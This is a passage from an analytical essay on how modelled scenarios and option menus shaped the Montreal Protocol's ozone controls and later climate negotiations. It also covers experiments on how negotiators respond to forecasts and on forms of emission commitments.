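| 5 | 25% cut | The same and CFC-113 | 80% | 2.8 |
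| 6 | 50% cut | Three CFCs and two halons | 80% | 2.7 |
| 8 | 50% cut | Three CFCs and two halons | 100% | 2.0 |
| 9 | Freeze in all countries from 1990 | Eight chemicals | 100% | 1.2 |

The EPA projected that even if every developed country complied with a 50% cut, emissions would be twice as high in 2050 as in 1985. This was because it assumed that, without controls, use would grow by an average of 2.5% a year until 2050, the middle rate that the Rome workshop had declined to endorse. It also assumed that developing countries could increase their use to 0.5 kg per person for CFC-11 and CFC-12 together, about two and a half times the world average. In the cases with 80% compliance, a fifth of developed countries' use also kept growing as if there were no treaty.

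The models projected ozone losses of 6.1% to 10.2% by 2050 under Case 1, and less than 2% under the worldwide freeze in Case 9. Every strategy in the set left some depletion. Case 9 required no cuts, but it produced the lowest chlorine level because it covered every country and more chemicals.

The scientists warned against reading too much into the agreement between models. The models shared much of the same chemistry, so a single mistake could affect them all, and nobody had adequately validated any of them against the real atmosphere. The participants also doubted the EPA's estimate that developing countries already accounted for nearly a quarter of CFC-11 and CFC-12 use. Because that share compounded over decades, it strongly influenced the results. They asked for more runs, including one with a 10% share.

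The comparison had two other important gaps. No case went beyond a 50% cut, though papers at Leesburg had examined cuts of 80% and 95% and the United States was proposing a near phase-out. This was probably because the modellers worked from Lang's draft, which gave a bracketed range of 10% to 50% for cuts. The models also left out polar cloud chemistry, which scientists later identified as a cause of the Antarctic ozone hole, the severe thinning that British researchers had reported in 1985.

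### From the draft article to a 50% cut

Lang's draft required a freeze at 1986 levels, followed by the bracketed cut. It offered two voting rules, under which the cut would take effect either unless two-thirds of the parties voted against it or only if two-thirds confirmed it. The final protocol, adopted in September 1987, froze CFC consumption from 1989, cut it by 20% from 1993 and brought the total cut to 50% from 1998. The last step was automatic unless a two-thirds majority, representing two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. Developing countries with low consumption received a ten-year delay.

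The scenarios probably had most influence on which chemicals the treaty covered. Much of the earlier debate had been about CFC-11 and CFC-12 alone. At Würzburg the scientists reported that chlorine would keep rising under a treaty limited to those two, because the use of CFC-113, a solvent popular in the electronics industry, was growing fast. Its emissions had roughly tripled between 1975 and 1985. The scientists also drew attention to halons, which are firefighting chemicals that contain bromine and destroy several times more ozone per kilogram than CFC-11. The final text covered five CFCs and three halons, but it only froze the halons, whereas Cases 6 to 8 had halved them.

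It is much harder to tell whether the menu affected the size of the cut. The 50% cut was the top of Lang's range and the largest the scientists had modelled. If the range acted as an anchor, it may have moved the European Community towards a larger cut and the United States towards a smaller one. But 50% lies between the modest cuts the Community was prepared to consider and the 95% the United States wanted, so ordinary bargaining could have produced it without any menu.

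The depth of the cut is also uncertain, because it depends on how fast CFC use would otherwise have grown. With growth of 2.5% a year, use would have been 34% higher in 1998 than in 1986, and the treaty limit would have been 63% below that level. The difference would have been 50% with no growth and 72% with 5% growth. On any of these assumptions, the treaty required a large change in behaviour. That change seems to have been cheap, since economists advising the parties judged in 1989 that the first 50% cut would cost little or nothing on balance. Governments did not have that estimate in 1987, and the experts at Rome had concluded that existing studies gave no comprehensive basis for estimating costs.

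### How the technical committees work

The protocol required its parties to reassess the controls at least every four years from 1990, and to convene panels of experts beforehand. The parties set up four panels, on atmospheric science, environmental effects, technology and economics, and later merged the last two into the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel. According to UNEP's *Final Report* (1989), 110 experts from 22 countries wrote the first technology report. It summarised the work of five technical options committees, which covered refrigeration, foams, solvents, aerosols and halons.

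Members come from companies, universities, research institutes and governments, and serve as individuals rather than as delegates. The parties approve the people who lead them. They endorsed Marta Pizano of Colombia and Ashley Woodcock of the United Kingdom as co-chairs of the panel for four more years, in a decision listed on InforMEA, a UN-supported database of environmental treaties.

A committee starts by dividing its industry by use, since the best replacement for a CFC depends on what the CFC does. For each use, the members list the substitutes and judge whether they are on sale, under test or still hypothetical. They also consider toxicity, fire risk, energy use and the life of existing equipment, and then estimate when the industry could switch. In 1989 the technology panel counted a reduction as feasible if it would not substantially worsen the performance or reliability of the products.

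The committees' findings varied greatly by use. Foam makers, who used a quarter of the world's CFCs, could cut by 60–70% by 1993 and by at least 95% by 1995. Electronics firms had no single replacement for CFC-113, but they had many partial ones, including water, alcohols, solvents made from plant oils and production methods that needed no cleaning. They could stop using it by 2000. Refrigeration would take longer, because existing cars and appliances would still need CFCs for servicing. Overall, the panel concluded that the world could cut CFCs by at least 95% by 2000. The halon experts could not agree on a timetable, though most thought a phase-out by 2005 was possible.

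This method gives governments information that only industry has. A regulator cannot easily check a manufacturer's claim that a chemical is irreplaceable, but an engineer who works for a rival or a customer often can. The method also creates conflicts of interest, since a member's employer may sell the old chemical or its replacement. The parties have returned to this problem repeatedly. The decisions listed with the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision I/3*, which established the panels, include rules on nominations, conduct and disclosure of interests.

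Some delegations complained that only two experts from developing countries had helped write the first economic report, and that it played down the price of substitutes, which would cost two to five times as much as CFCs. They argued that companies would produce substitutes commercially only if governments restricted CFCs. This was an argument about who should pay, but it also shows that feasibility estimates for technology are unusual, because an option can become feasible as a result of governments choosing it. The panels themselves expected companies to develop additional, cheaper methods before 2000 if governments scheduled a phase-out.

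### Chlorine scenarios and the phase-out

By 1989 the scientists had also begun comparing options by the amount of chlorine in the atmosphere, which they could calculate more directly from emissions. At Würzburg they had reported percentage losses of ozone, which varied from model to model. The Antarctic hole had appeared when chlorine reached 1.5–2 parts per billion, which gave them a threshold, and the level in 1989 was about 3 parts per billion.

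| Scenario, with every country taking part | Chlorine in 2050 (parts per billion) |
|---|---|
| 1987 protocol unchanged | About 8 |
| End CFCs only | About 6 |
| End CFCs and freeze methyl chloroform | About 4.5 |
| End CFCs, methyl chloroform and carbon tetrachloride | About 3.5 |
| The same, with fewer and less harmful chlorine-based substitutes | Slightly below 3 |

On this measure, the protocol that governments had just negotiated would allow chlorine to nearly triple. The table also shows the importance of methyl chloroform, a cheap solvent that does far less damage per kilogram than a CFC but that industry used in enormous quantities. A phase-out of CFCs alone, the most prominent proposal at the time, would have left chlorine at about twice its 1989 level.

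Further calculations showed how delay would affect recovery. If countries phased out CFCs and the other main chlorine compounds in 1995, chlorine would fall below 2 parts per billion in 2049. If they waited until 2000, it would do so in 2065, and if they waited until 2005, in 2081. If partial compliance meant only a 90% cut, chlorine would stay above that level until after 2150. By contrast, giving developing countries 15 extra years would delay recovery by only five to ten years. One delegation used this result to argue for a later deadline for developing countries. The concession made the treaty less demanding for them, but it was a way to increase participation with relatively little delay to recovery.

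In August 1989, Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian scientist who headed UNEP, presented the parties' working group with proposals that closely followed the technology panel. He proposed cutting CFC consumption by 95% by 2000 and ending it by 2005, halving halons by 1995, and phasing out methyl chloroform and carbon tetrachloride. Several delegations wanted to end CFCs sooner. In a declaration at Helsinki in May, before the panels presented their reports to the group, many governments had already called for a CFC phase-out by 2000 at the latest. The reports therefore cannot be the reason governments supported a phase-out in principle.

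They had a better chance of influencing the decision on the two solvents. In August some delegations still wanted more studies before accepting any limits on them. In London in June 1990, the parties agreed to end CFCs, halons and carbon tetrachloride by 2000 and methyl chloroform by 2005. They also created the Multilateral Fund to help developing countries pay for the change.

In Copenhagen in 1992, the parties moved up the deadlines for ending production in developed countries to 1996 for CFCs and 1994 for halons. Both dates were earlier than most experts had thought possible in 1989. The panel's first estimates therefore seem to have served as a minimum rather than a maximum, and the committees revised them as companies found new solutions.

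However, the lists of substitutes included two groups of greenhouse gases: hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which damage ozone less than CFCs, and hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine. The panel had considered both essential for a rapid phase-out. Tolba warned in 1989 that governments needed to place careful limits on replacements, and the protocol later had to regulate both groups. Under the Kigali Amendment of 2016, countries are to cut HFCs by 80–85% over roughly three decades. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), almost all parties have met their first targets, and world production and consumption peaked in 2023.

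### The debate about reorganising the panel

The parties have been considering since 2023 whether the panel still has the right structure. In *Decision XXXV/20* (ECOLEX, 2023), they noted the panel's account of its composition, balance and workload, and asked it to propose options for organising itself and its committees. IISD, a research institute that covers environmental negotiations, reports that they considered those options at a working-group meeting in 2026.

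The original committees looked for replacements for particular chemicals. One difficulty is that governments now also want advice on energy efficiency, building design and the recovery of gases from old equipment, which cut across the traditional sectors. Some of the old problems remain too. At the same meeting, the parties discussed aircraft fire extinguishers that still use halon 1301.

The panel also estimates how much money developing countries will need. It gave the 2026 meeting a first assessment for 2027–2029, and the parties told it what to examine in a supplementary report. In November they approved $695 million for the Multilateral Fund, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). Governments can therefore ask for changes to the menu before they bargain over it, which makes the panel more useful to them but makes its influence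 harder to separate from theirs.

### Other explanations for the treaty's strength

The Antarctic ozone hole raised public concern but had little place in the official analysis for the Montreal Protocol, though many people assume it produced the treaty. At Leesburg, NASA scientist Robert Watson advised participants not to let the hole influence their approach to a protocol until researchers had studied it for another year or two. The strongest evidence that chlorine caused the hole became public only after governments had adopted the treaty. The hole was much more important to the decisions of 1990, because it gave scientists the threshold against which they judged every option.

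DuPont's commercial interests are another possible explanation. The company had a large research budget, so a worldwide shift to expensive substitutes might have given it an advantage over smaller rivals. In September 1986, shortly after Leesburg, an American industry coalition that included DuPont endorsed international limits on the growth of CFCs. But DuPont did not have a replacement ready. According to UNEP's report on the Rome workshop, Paul Halter, a DuPont manager, said the company had spent significant amounts on alternatives without success, and that any it did develop would probably cost three to six times as much as existing CFCs. American producers also faced possible domestic regulation, so they had a reason to want the same rules for foreign competitors. That can explain why they accepted a treaty, but a freeze would have met this need just as well as a 50% cut. In March 1988,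 more than a year before the technology panel reported, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

American trade pressure may have moved European governments. In early 1987 members of Congress introduced bills to restrict imports from countries without comparable controls. The protocol restricts trade with countries that stay outside it, which gave importers of CFCs a strong reason to join. The preparatory work played some part here too, since Stephen Andersen of the EPA had argued at Leesburg that trade rules could encourage other countries to join. Such threats explain the treaty's wide participation well, but not why it covered CFC-113 and halons.

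Tolba's leadership is hard to separate from the option menus as a cause, because he exercised much of it through them. UNEP organised the workshops and selected the cases for Würzburg. In 1987 Tolba also met privately with the heads of key delegations, and they worked on the figures before the full group saw them. A less determined official might have achieved less with the same scenarios.

The two best-known histories of the negotiations weigh these causes differently. Benedick's *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991), a participant's account, gives much of the credit to American and UNEP leadership and to the workshops, where officials could explore the options before they had to defend positions. Edward Parson's *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) puts more weight on authoritative scientific assessments. Parson argues that scientific claims about ozone were well known for years without changing policy,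 and that they began to constrain governments once official assessments endorsed them. Neither author thinks the ozone hole drove the 1987 agreement.

They also differ in which period they treat as most instructive. Benedick focuses mainly on how diplomats reached the first agreement. Parson gives more attention to the years after 1987. In that period, stricter controls led companies to look for substitutes, the committees spread the findings, and governments used them to tighten the controls again. World use of the chemicals fell by nearly 95% within about ten years, faster than even the boldest forecasts.

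The workshop records partly support both accounts. Benedick's fits Leesburg, where participants moved from the two blocs' proposals toward new ones, though he chaired that meeting and may have been inclined to judge it favorably. It fits Rome less well, since the experts there could not agree on a growth rate. Parson's account fits Würzburg better, because delegations could not judge an American analysis in February but had similar results from European and American modellers by April. His account also explains more of what followed, because foam manufacturers needed to know how to do without CFCs, and good relations among the negotiators of 1987 could not have provided that knowledge.

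## Climate: how forecasts and emission pathways are presented to negotiators

The ozone records show what modellers told delegates, but not how much of it the delegates believed. Bosetti, Weber and colleagues tested this directly at the 2015 climate conference in Paris. For *COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts* (2017), they interviewed 217 policymakers from more than 100 countries, showed them forecasts from climate models and measured how much their expectations changed. The paper describes more than half of them as active negotiators, although a table in its supplement lists 104, just under half. Eight were heads of delegation.

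### The Paris experiment

The interviews took place at the conference where governments agreed to hold warming "well below" 2°C. Governments had recently submitted national pledges to limit their emissions, most of them up to 2030. The interviewers asked participants to assume that every government would keep its pledge, and to estimate the probability that warming since pre-industrial times would be less than 2°C, 2–3°C, 3–4°C or more than 4°C by 2100. These estimates, made before participants saw the new evidence, are their priors. Participants thought 2–3°C the most likely outcome, followed by 3–4°C. The median probability for staying below 2°C was 8%.

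The interviewers then described one specific future, in which global emissions stay roughly flat after 2030, and showed a chart of the warming that 30 climate models implied for it. Each participant saw one of three versions of the chart, chosen at random:

- Format 1 was a box covering the middle 90% of the projections, with a line at the mean.
- Format 2 added a dot for each model that fell outside the box.
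- Format 3 showed a dot for every model.

Participants then estimated the four probabilities again, this time taking the emissions path as given. About 19% adopted the forecast almost exactly and another 61% moved towards it, while 18% did not change any of their answers.

Most of those who changed their estimates did not change them much. Bosetti and colleagues measured the distance between two sets of probabilities by squaring the difference for each temperature range, adding the squares and taking the square root. Identical answers score 0, and two people who are each certain of a different range score about 1.41.

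| Distance between | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| First answers and the forecast | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| First answers and second answers | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Second answers and the forecast | 0.32 | 0.29 |

Seeing the forecast closed only about a fifth of the average gap, and participants' second answers were still closer to their prior beliefs than to the models' forecast.

Showing every model, as Format 3 did, helped somewhat. Across the four temperature ranges combined, participants who saw Format 3 were 12 to 19 percentage points more likely to move closer to the forecast than those who saw Format 1, though Format 3 had no advantage for the range above 4°C. Format 2 made no difference. Format 3's advantage was not statistically significant on other measures, including the overall distance in the table. Format 3 may have led more people to move toward the forecast without changing how far they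 moved.

In May 2016 the researchers repeated the experiment with MBA students from seven European business schools playing national delegates in a two-day simulation. (The paper gives the number of students as 140 in one place and 113 in others.) The students' priors were similar to the policymakers', but the students gave the forecast more weight, and a quarter of them adopted it almost exactly. Among people who saw Format 1, students were about 20 percentage points more likely than policymakers to move closer to the forecast. The format made no significant difference to the students, so the gap between the two groups mostly disappeared with Format 3. Results from the many bargaining experiments that rely on students may therefore not apply to policymakers.

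Bosetti and colleagues suggest three reasons for the policymakers' inertia. The policymakers were more confident in their first answers than the students were (median 5 against 4 on a seven-point scale). Negotiators may also have hesitated to give a number that conflicted with their government's position, and they did move towards the forecast less often than other policymakers at the conference. Finally, some participants may not have accepted the flat emissions path and instead answered according to what they expected to happen, in which case part of the apparent inertia came from disagreement about emissions rather than climate science.

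The researchers regard adopting the forecast as the rational response for anyone without private knowledge of the models. That seems a little strict, because climate models share assumptions, as the ozone models did. A sensible delegate might therefore think the true uncertainty is wider than the spread of dots.

The experiment gives little support for the prediction that scenario sets most affect governments that expect to suffer. Policymakers from vulnerable countries expected more warming than those from rich countries, but their second answers were further from the forecast than those of rich-country policymakers who were not negotiators.

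The experiment tested only whether a forecast changes beliefs, which is the first step towards changing a treaty. A single chart shown in a short interview changed beliefs slightly. Participants did not negotiate a treaty text, and the researchers did not ask which goal they favoured or whether their governments' positions changed later. A delegate who comes to expect more warming might want a stricter treaty, or might decide that a strict goal is hopeless. Participants also saw one future in three formats, not a choice between futures.

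### How modellers build emission pathways

The flat path in the experiment is a simple emission pathway, a projection of greenhouse gas emissions year by year. Most of the pathways in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) come from integrated assessment models, which represent the economy, the energy system and land use together. Modellers enter assumptions about population, economic growth and the cost of each technology, and set a limit on warming. The model calculates the cheapest combination of measures that meets the limit.

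The limit on warming usually takes the form of a carbon budget. Warming rises roughly in proportion to the total carbon dioxide people have emitted, so a given limit allows only a fixed amount. Stopping warming at any level also requires net-zero emissions, meaning that people remove as much carbon dioxide from the air as they add.

*Does a change in the 'global net zero' language matter?* (Parris, Anger-Kraavi and Peters, 2023) uses a remaining budget of 500 billion tonnes for 1.5°C. Suppose the world emits 40 billion tonnes a year and, once it starts cutting, cuts by the same amount every year. Reaching zero over 25 years would use up the budget exactly, since ½ × 40 × 25 = 500. The table compares this with two pathways in which cuts start five years later.

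| | Start now, cut over 25 years | Wait 5 years, cut over 15 | Wait 5 years, cut over 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until net zero | 25 | 20 | 30 |
| Cut each year (billion tonnes) | 1.6 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| Total emitted (billion tonnes) | 500 | 500 | 700 |
| To be removed later (billion tonnes) | 0 | 0 | 200 |

In the last column, the world exceeds the budget and later removes the excess, for example 4 billion tonnes a year for 50 years. Modellers call this an overshoot because the temperature passes the limit before coming back down. The main removal method in the models has been bioenergy with carbon capture and storage, which means growing plants, burning them for energy and burying the carbon dioxide. If modellers assume that this will work on a large scale, the world in their pathways can start cutting emissions five years later without having to cut any faster.

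### Comparing 1.5°C with 2°C

The European Union's environment ministers proposed a limit of 2°C in 1996. According to Schleussner, Rogelj and colleagues in *Science and policy characteristics of the Paris Agreement temperature goal*, about 100 countries called for 1.5°C instead at the Copenhagen conference in 2009. A year later governments formally adopted 2°C but agreed to review it and to consider 1.5°C as an alternative. The stricter option was on the agenda because vulnerable countries had demanded it. Schleussner and colleagues note that scientists at first took little interest in it.

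The review included a structured expert dialogue, a series of meetings between June 2013 and February 2015 at which delegates could question scientists. The co-facilitators' *Report on the structured expert dialogue on the 2013–2015 review* (UNFCCC, 2015) records that delegates asked about 260 questions of more than 70 experts. The dialogue gave delegates much longer exposure to the evidence than one chart in an interview would.

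Few studies of a 1.5°C world existed, so the IPCC's experts had to improvise. They had already rated many risks on a scale starting at "very low", and they estimated that the average risk would be half a level higher at 2°C than at 1.5°C. They also said that at 1.5°C up to half of coral reefs might survive, long-term sea-level rise might stay below a metre, and most species could move fast enough to keep up with the changing climate. At 2°C, the sea might rise by more than a metre, and some species could not keep up.

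According to the experts in the dialogue, the stricter goal required the same technologies as 2°C, but countries would have to deploy them faster and reduce energy demand earlier, at a higher cost. The available pathways also relied on overshoot and large-scale carbon removal, and the experts warned that growing bioenergy crops on that scale could threaten food supplies and biodiversity.

The co-facilitators concluded that the science on 1.5°C was "less robust" but that 2°C was not a safe level. They advised governments to treat 2°C as a "defence line" and to consider keeping warming "well below 2°C". In December 2015 the Paris Agreement set the goal of holding warming to "well below 2°C" and "pursuing efforts" to limit it to 1.5°C.

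The shared phrase suggests that the dialogue influenced the text, but matching language is weak evidence. *A history of the 1.5°C target* (Cointe and Guillemot, 2023) traces the goal to political pressure within the negotiations and finds that the IPCC endorsed it afterwards, in a special report that governments had requested. The dialogue probably mattered most because it undermined the argument that science had shown 2°C to be safe. Supporters of 1.5°C could then cite an official document. Climate Action Network did so within weeks in its *2013-2015 Review of the UNFCCC* (2015), urging governments to turn the findings into concrete results in the talks.

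### How net zero by 2050 became a standard demand

The Paris Agreement also calls for a balance between emissions and removals "in the second half of this century", without giving a year. The UN Environment Programme had told the dialogue that to stay within 2°C the world would need to reach net zero for carbon dioxide between 2055 and 2070, and for all greenhouse gases between 2080 and 2100. In 2018 the IPCC's special report found that pathways with little or no overshoot of 1.5°C reached net-zero carbon dioxide around 2050.

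The 2050 date spread quickly. Parris and colleagues reviewed 25 net-zero initiatives for businesses and campaign groups and found that the vast majority required members to commit to net zero by 2050 or sooner. By the end of 2022, 88 countries had a net-zero target of some kind, and 21 of them had written theirs into law.

The 2050 net-zero date works as a focal point, and people have been reluctant to move it. The IPCC's next assessment put net zero for comparable pathways at 2050–2055. At the Glasgow climate conference in 2021, Parris and colleagues had asked 426 participants whether they preferred long-term targets to stay fixed or to change with new information. On a seven-point scale, 66.5% chose the fixed side and 22% the flexible side. Negotiators and people from developing countries accounted for much of the support for flexibility. The survey is indirect evidence about the 2050 date,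 because the question used net zero by 2050 only as an example. The researchers did not want to start rumours that the date was about to change.

As the date spread, people also lost track of what it meant. It referred to carbon dioxide, but many organisations apply it to all greenhouse gases. This made the demand stricter than the pathways behind it, since comparable pathways for all greenhouse gases reach net zero only in 2070–2075. The demand is also weak in one way, because governments often adopt net-zero targets without intermediate targets or specific policies (Van Coppenolle, 2022).

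### Whether the pathways raised ambition

Those who think the pathways raised ambition argue that they made it possible to discuss 1.5°C. A government can easily dismiss a goal if nobody has described how to reach it. Once a pathway sets out dates, technologies and a cost, delegates can argue about those. According to Parris and colleagues, modellers initially doubted that 1.5°C was physically possible, and they developed the goal together with policymakers. Campaigners, investors and courts could then use the net-zero date as a simple standard for judging any government or company.

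Critics object that the pathways relied on carbon removal on a scale nobody had demonstrated. McLaren and Markusson, in *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets*, trace a longer pattern that began in the 1980s. Governments first talked of stabilising the climate, then of percentage cuts in emissions, concentrations of carbon dioxide, carbon budgets and finally temperature limits. Models and promised technologies, from nuclear power to carbon removal, changed along with the targets. McLaren and Markusson argue that these changes allowed governments to keep putting off action.

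A passage in the dialogue's report fits their argument well. Experts warned delegates against simply dividing the carbon budget by current emissions to see how many years were left, because ignoring later carbon removal might make the temperature limit look too hard to reach. The experts were right about how the pathways worked, but they were also telling governments that the deadline was less firm than it looked.

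However, experts at the same meetings told delegates plainly that delay would require faster cuts later. To stay below 2°C, countries would need to reduce carbon dioxide emissions by about 3% a year after 2030 if they made substantial cuts before then, but by about 6% a year if they only kept their existing pledges. The experts added that relying on carbon dioxide removal would be much riskier if emissions in 2030 were high. They expected some removal to be necessary regardless, to offset emissions that countries cannot eliminate, such as those from farming.

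The two sides disagree mainly about what governments would have done if modellers had left out large-scale carbon removal. Critics assume that governments would have faced an urgent deadline and cut emissions sooner. But modellers might instead have reported that 1.5°C was impossible, and governments might have settled for 2°C or a weaker target. We cannot observe either alternative, and governments had other reasons to delay, including cost and the interests of fossil fuel producers.

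The assumption probably helped reluctant governments accept the strict goal by making it look affordable, but also reduced the pressure for immediate cuts by moving part of the work to later decades. If ambition means a change in what states do, the second effect may matter more, because the temperature goal does not oblige any particular state to cut emissions. Schleussner and colleagues judged the pledges for 2020–2030 insufficient to meet the goal. The World Resources Institute reports that 2024 was the first single year more than 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels, though the goal refers to a long-term average.

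### Mapping rival pathways

If the assumptions behind a scenario set can influence a goal, one remedy is to show several sets of assumptions side by side. Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015), in *Cartography of pathways*, propose that scientific assessments work like maps. Researchers would chart the alternative routes and their consequences, and politicians would choose a route.

The proposal rests on an argument that Edenhofer and Kowarsch take from the philosopher John Dewey, that nobody can judge a goal properly before knowing what it takes to achieve it. They therefore reject the common view that politicians choose the goal and scientists find the best way to reach it. Suppose a government wants to keep warming below 2°C at the lowest cost, and the cheapest route uses a great deal of bioenergy. Growing the crops may raise food prices and change land use in ways that cause new emissions. The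 government may then decide that food security matters too and revise its plan, or even the 2°C goal.

An assessment of this kind would start by working with the people affected to define the problem, including any disagreement about what it is. Researchers would then work out the costs, risks and side effects of several pathways, for example ones leading to 1.5°C, 2°C and 3.5°C. Governments would choose policies after a public debate, and researchers would later check what those policies had done. Scientists would need to agree only on the quality of each pathway's analysis, not on which pathway is best.

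Someone still has to decide which pathways to include. Edenhofer and Kowarsch recognise this and quote the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who called defining the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power". They propose involving policymakers and other interested groups in the selection and including pathways that reflect opposing political views. This makes it harder for one side to present its preference as a scientific necessity, but it also gives governments a way to keep unwelcome options out. Edenhofer and Kowarsch expect many governments to resist having their policies evaluated.

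A map would not necessarily raise ambition either. If the options are 1.5°C, 2°C and 3.5°C, the compromise effect would favour 2°C because it is the middle option. Adding 1°C would make 1.5°C look more moderate. Edenhofer and Kowarsch would probably accept this, since they want better-informed choices and say that learning about side effects could lead a society to relax a goal.

They believe that the IPCC's working group on cutting emissions, which Edenhofer co-chaired, already follows their approach to some extent. Its 2014 report compared several levels of ambition without recommending one. In *Navigating the political*, however, van Vuuren, van Beek and colleagues (2022) question whether the models behind such work are politically neutral. They studied how modellers responded to the 1.5°C goal and describe a process of "political calibration", in which modellers adjusted their work to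 stay relevant to policymakers. They recommend that modellers work with a wider range of people.

### Who builds the scenarios and which futures are missing

A fairly small group of research institutes, mostly in rich countries, produces most of the global pathways. They usually use least-cost models, which place emissions cuts wherever they are cheapest, regardless of who can afford them. IPCC experts told the dialogue that this distributes costs in roughly the opposite way to what fairness would suggest, and that Africa would face the highest costs relative to its income. Governments can correct this by having rich countries pay for cuts elsewhere. But a delegate from a poor country who sees only the least-cost pathway may reasonably take it as a proposal that the poor should pay, and so have a reason to resist the goal attached to it.

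Brutschin (2025) used eight global models to examine how the regional division of effort changes when modellers account for how much each region is able to do. The scenarios stay within the Paris temperature goal, so if some regions do less, others have to do more.

Emission pathways also largely leave out politics. Modellers usually start from the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, a standard set of storylines about population, growth and technology. *Climate futures require politics*, a 2026 comment by Leininger, Buhaug and colleagues, points out that these storylines do not yet quantify political development. A pathway may therefore assume that a government with few capable officials can close its coal plants as fast as one with many. *Feasibility of peak temperature targets in light of institutional constraints* raises a similar concern. The IPCC's sixth assessment included 97 scenarios that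 kept warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, but other researchers have questioned whether they are feasible.

Most pathways also assume continued economic growth. *Policy mixes for sustainable development pathways* (Dombrowsky, Iacobuţă and colleagues, 2024) examines three newer pathways that differ more in their politics. One relies on markets and innovation, one on governments managing shared global resources, and one on people consuming less in a post-growth economy.

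Filling these gaps could raise or lower ambition. Including realistic limits on what governments can do would make strict goals look harder to reach, and a reluctant state could cite those limits to argue for a weaker goal. A low-consumption pathway could reach the same goal with less carbon removal, but a government that has promised voters growth may refuse to consider it.

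## The kind of commitment put up for negotiation

An emission pathway gives a total for the whole world, but a treaty needs commitments from individual states. Someone has to choose the form of these commitments before governments can bargain over how strict they should be. Each government could set its own target, or they could all negotiate either a full list of national limits or one number that applies to everyone. An official who drafts an options paper with three possible levels of national cuts has already chosen the form, perhaps without noticing.

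### Kyoto caps, Paris pledges and a common carbon price

In the Kyoto Protocol talks, developed countries tried to agree on a set of national emission caps, each suited to the country's circumstances. *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation* (Schmidt and Ockenfels, 2021) reports that they never found a set everyone would accept. In the end, each country chose its own cap, which became part of the protocol. Some countries later withdrew or missed their targets.

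For the Paris Agreement, governments stopped looking for a common list and instead had each country submit its own pledge, called a nationally determined contribution. Countries are supposed to replace their pledges with stronger ones every five years. Every member of the UN climate convention signed the agreement, but the pledges fell far short of what was needed to meet its temperature goal.

Martin Weitzman, William Nordhaus and other economists have proposed negotiating a minimum price on carbon emissions instead. Every participating country would charge at least that price, through a tax, a market in emission permits or both. Economists had long favoured carbon prices as a cheap way to cut emissions. The newer argument is that countries can agree more easily on one price than on a separate number for each of nearly two hundred countries, and that a government arguing for a higher price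 knows the others will have to charge it too.

### The experiment

Schmidt and Ockenfels tested these three kinds of commitment on students in Munich in 2018. Players in groups of four could invest in a common project. Each unit invested paid a return to all four players, but the players started with different amounts of money and received different returns.

| Player | Starting money | Return on each unit anyone invests | Final payoff if all four invest 75 |
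|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 0.4 | 245 |
| B | 120 | 0.4 | 165 |
| C | 100 | 0.8 | 265 |
| D | 80 | 0.6 | 185 |

Each unit invested earned the group 2.2 units in total but always returned less than one to the investor. A selfish player would therefore invest nothing, although all four would be better off if everyone invested. The group earned most when investments added up to 300, the social optimum. The instructions did not mention climate change.

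Each round had four steps:

1. The players decided separately whether to join the negotiation.
2. Those who joined had three minutes to post and revise proposals, and could see what each proposal would pay everyone.
3. They made their commitments.
4. All four players, including any who had stayed out, chose how much to invest. Players who had committed themselves had to invest at least that much.

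The designs differed in what the players negotiated. With individual pledges, each player committed only to their own investment. With a tailored package, players proposed a separate amount for each player, and a package took effect only if everyone accepted it. With a uniform minimum, each player proposed one amount for everyone, and the lowest proposal became binding on all players.

The table gives commitments and investments as a percentage of the social optimum, averaged over all players, including those who stayed out.

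| | Individual pledges | Tailored package | Uniform minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Commitments enforced** | | | |
| Players who took part | 83% | 88% | 82% |
| Average commitment | 40% | 33% | 73% |
| Average investment | 45% | 48% | 83% |
| **Commitments not enforced** | | | |
| Players who took part | 83% | 89% | 87% |
| Average commitment | 65% | 25% | 78% |
| Average investment | 34% | 34% | 52% |

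Participation hardly differed, so the uniform minimum did not produce deeper commitments by driving players away. The tailored package did badly because only 43% of its negotiations ended in agreement. When players agreed on a package, they committed to 87% of the optimum, almost as much as negotiators under the uniform minimum (89%) and far more than those making individual pledges (48%). Many players whose talks failed invested something anyway, which explains why investment exceeded commitments.

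The players who negotiated packages struggled to agree because many packages would have made everyone better off, and each player preferred one in which the others contributed more. A shortage of time does not seem to have caused the failures. When asked afterwards whether more time would have helped, 62.5% of these players gave one of the two most negative answers on a seven-point scale.

A further test by Schmidt and Ockenfels supports this explanation. When all four players had the same money and returns, investment was 58% of the optimum with the tailored package, 57% with the uniform minimum and 41% with individual pledges. For equal players, the obvious package is for everyone to invest the same amount. The uniform minimum therefore helped unequal players mainly by giving them a focal point they otherwise lacked.

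### Why a high proposal is safe

Suppose A proposes a minimum of 80, B 60, C 80 and D 40. D's proposal is the lowest, so all four must invest 40. If D proposes 50 instead, everyone invests 10 more. D invests an extra 10 and receives 0.6 × 40 = 24, a net gain of 14. If D raised only an individual pledge by 10, D would receive 0.6 × 10 = 6, a net loss of 4.

A can safely propose 80, because A has to invest only 40 as long as D proposes 40. Players therefore do best to propose the level they would like everyone to adopt. With individual pledges, a player who offers a lot can end up paying for players who offer little.

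The rule works only if it binds enough players. With four participants, A gets back 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 for each unit the minimum rises. With two, A gets back only 0.8, so A does best to propose zero.

The rule's success also depends on players wanting similar things. Under the lowest-proposal rule, the least enthusiastic participant decides how far everyone goes, much as in Underdal's law. The experiment produced good results because even its least enthusiastic players did best with a minimum of 75, which was the social optimum. In the earlier example of five states, State 2 would propose 2 and the treaty would settle there, although State 2 would have accepted anything up to 4 under consensus. A chair who offered a single well-judged text might do better.

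Schmidt and Ockenfels recognise that, among 192 countries, some will always reject an ambitious climate policy. They favour Nordhaus's idea of a "climate club", in which a few large economies agree on a carbon price first and then use border taxes and financial support to bring in others. In the five-state example, starting without State 2 would raise the lowest proposal from 2 to 4.

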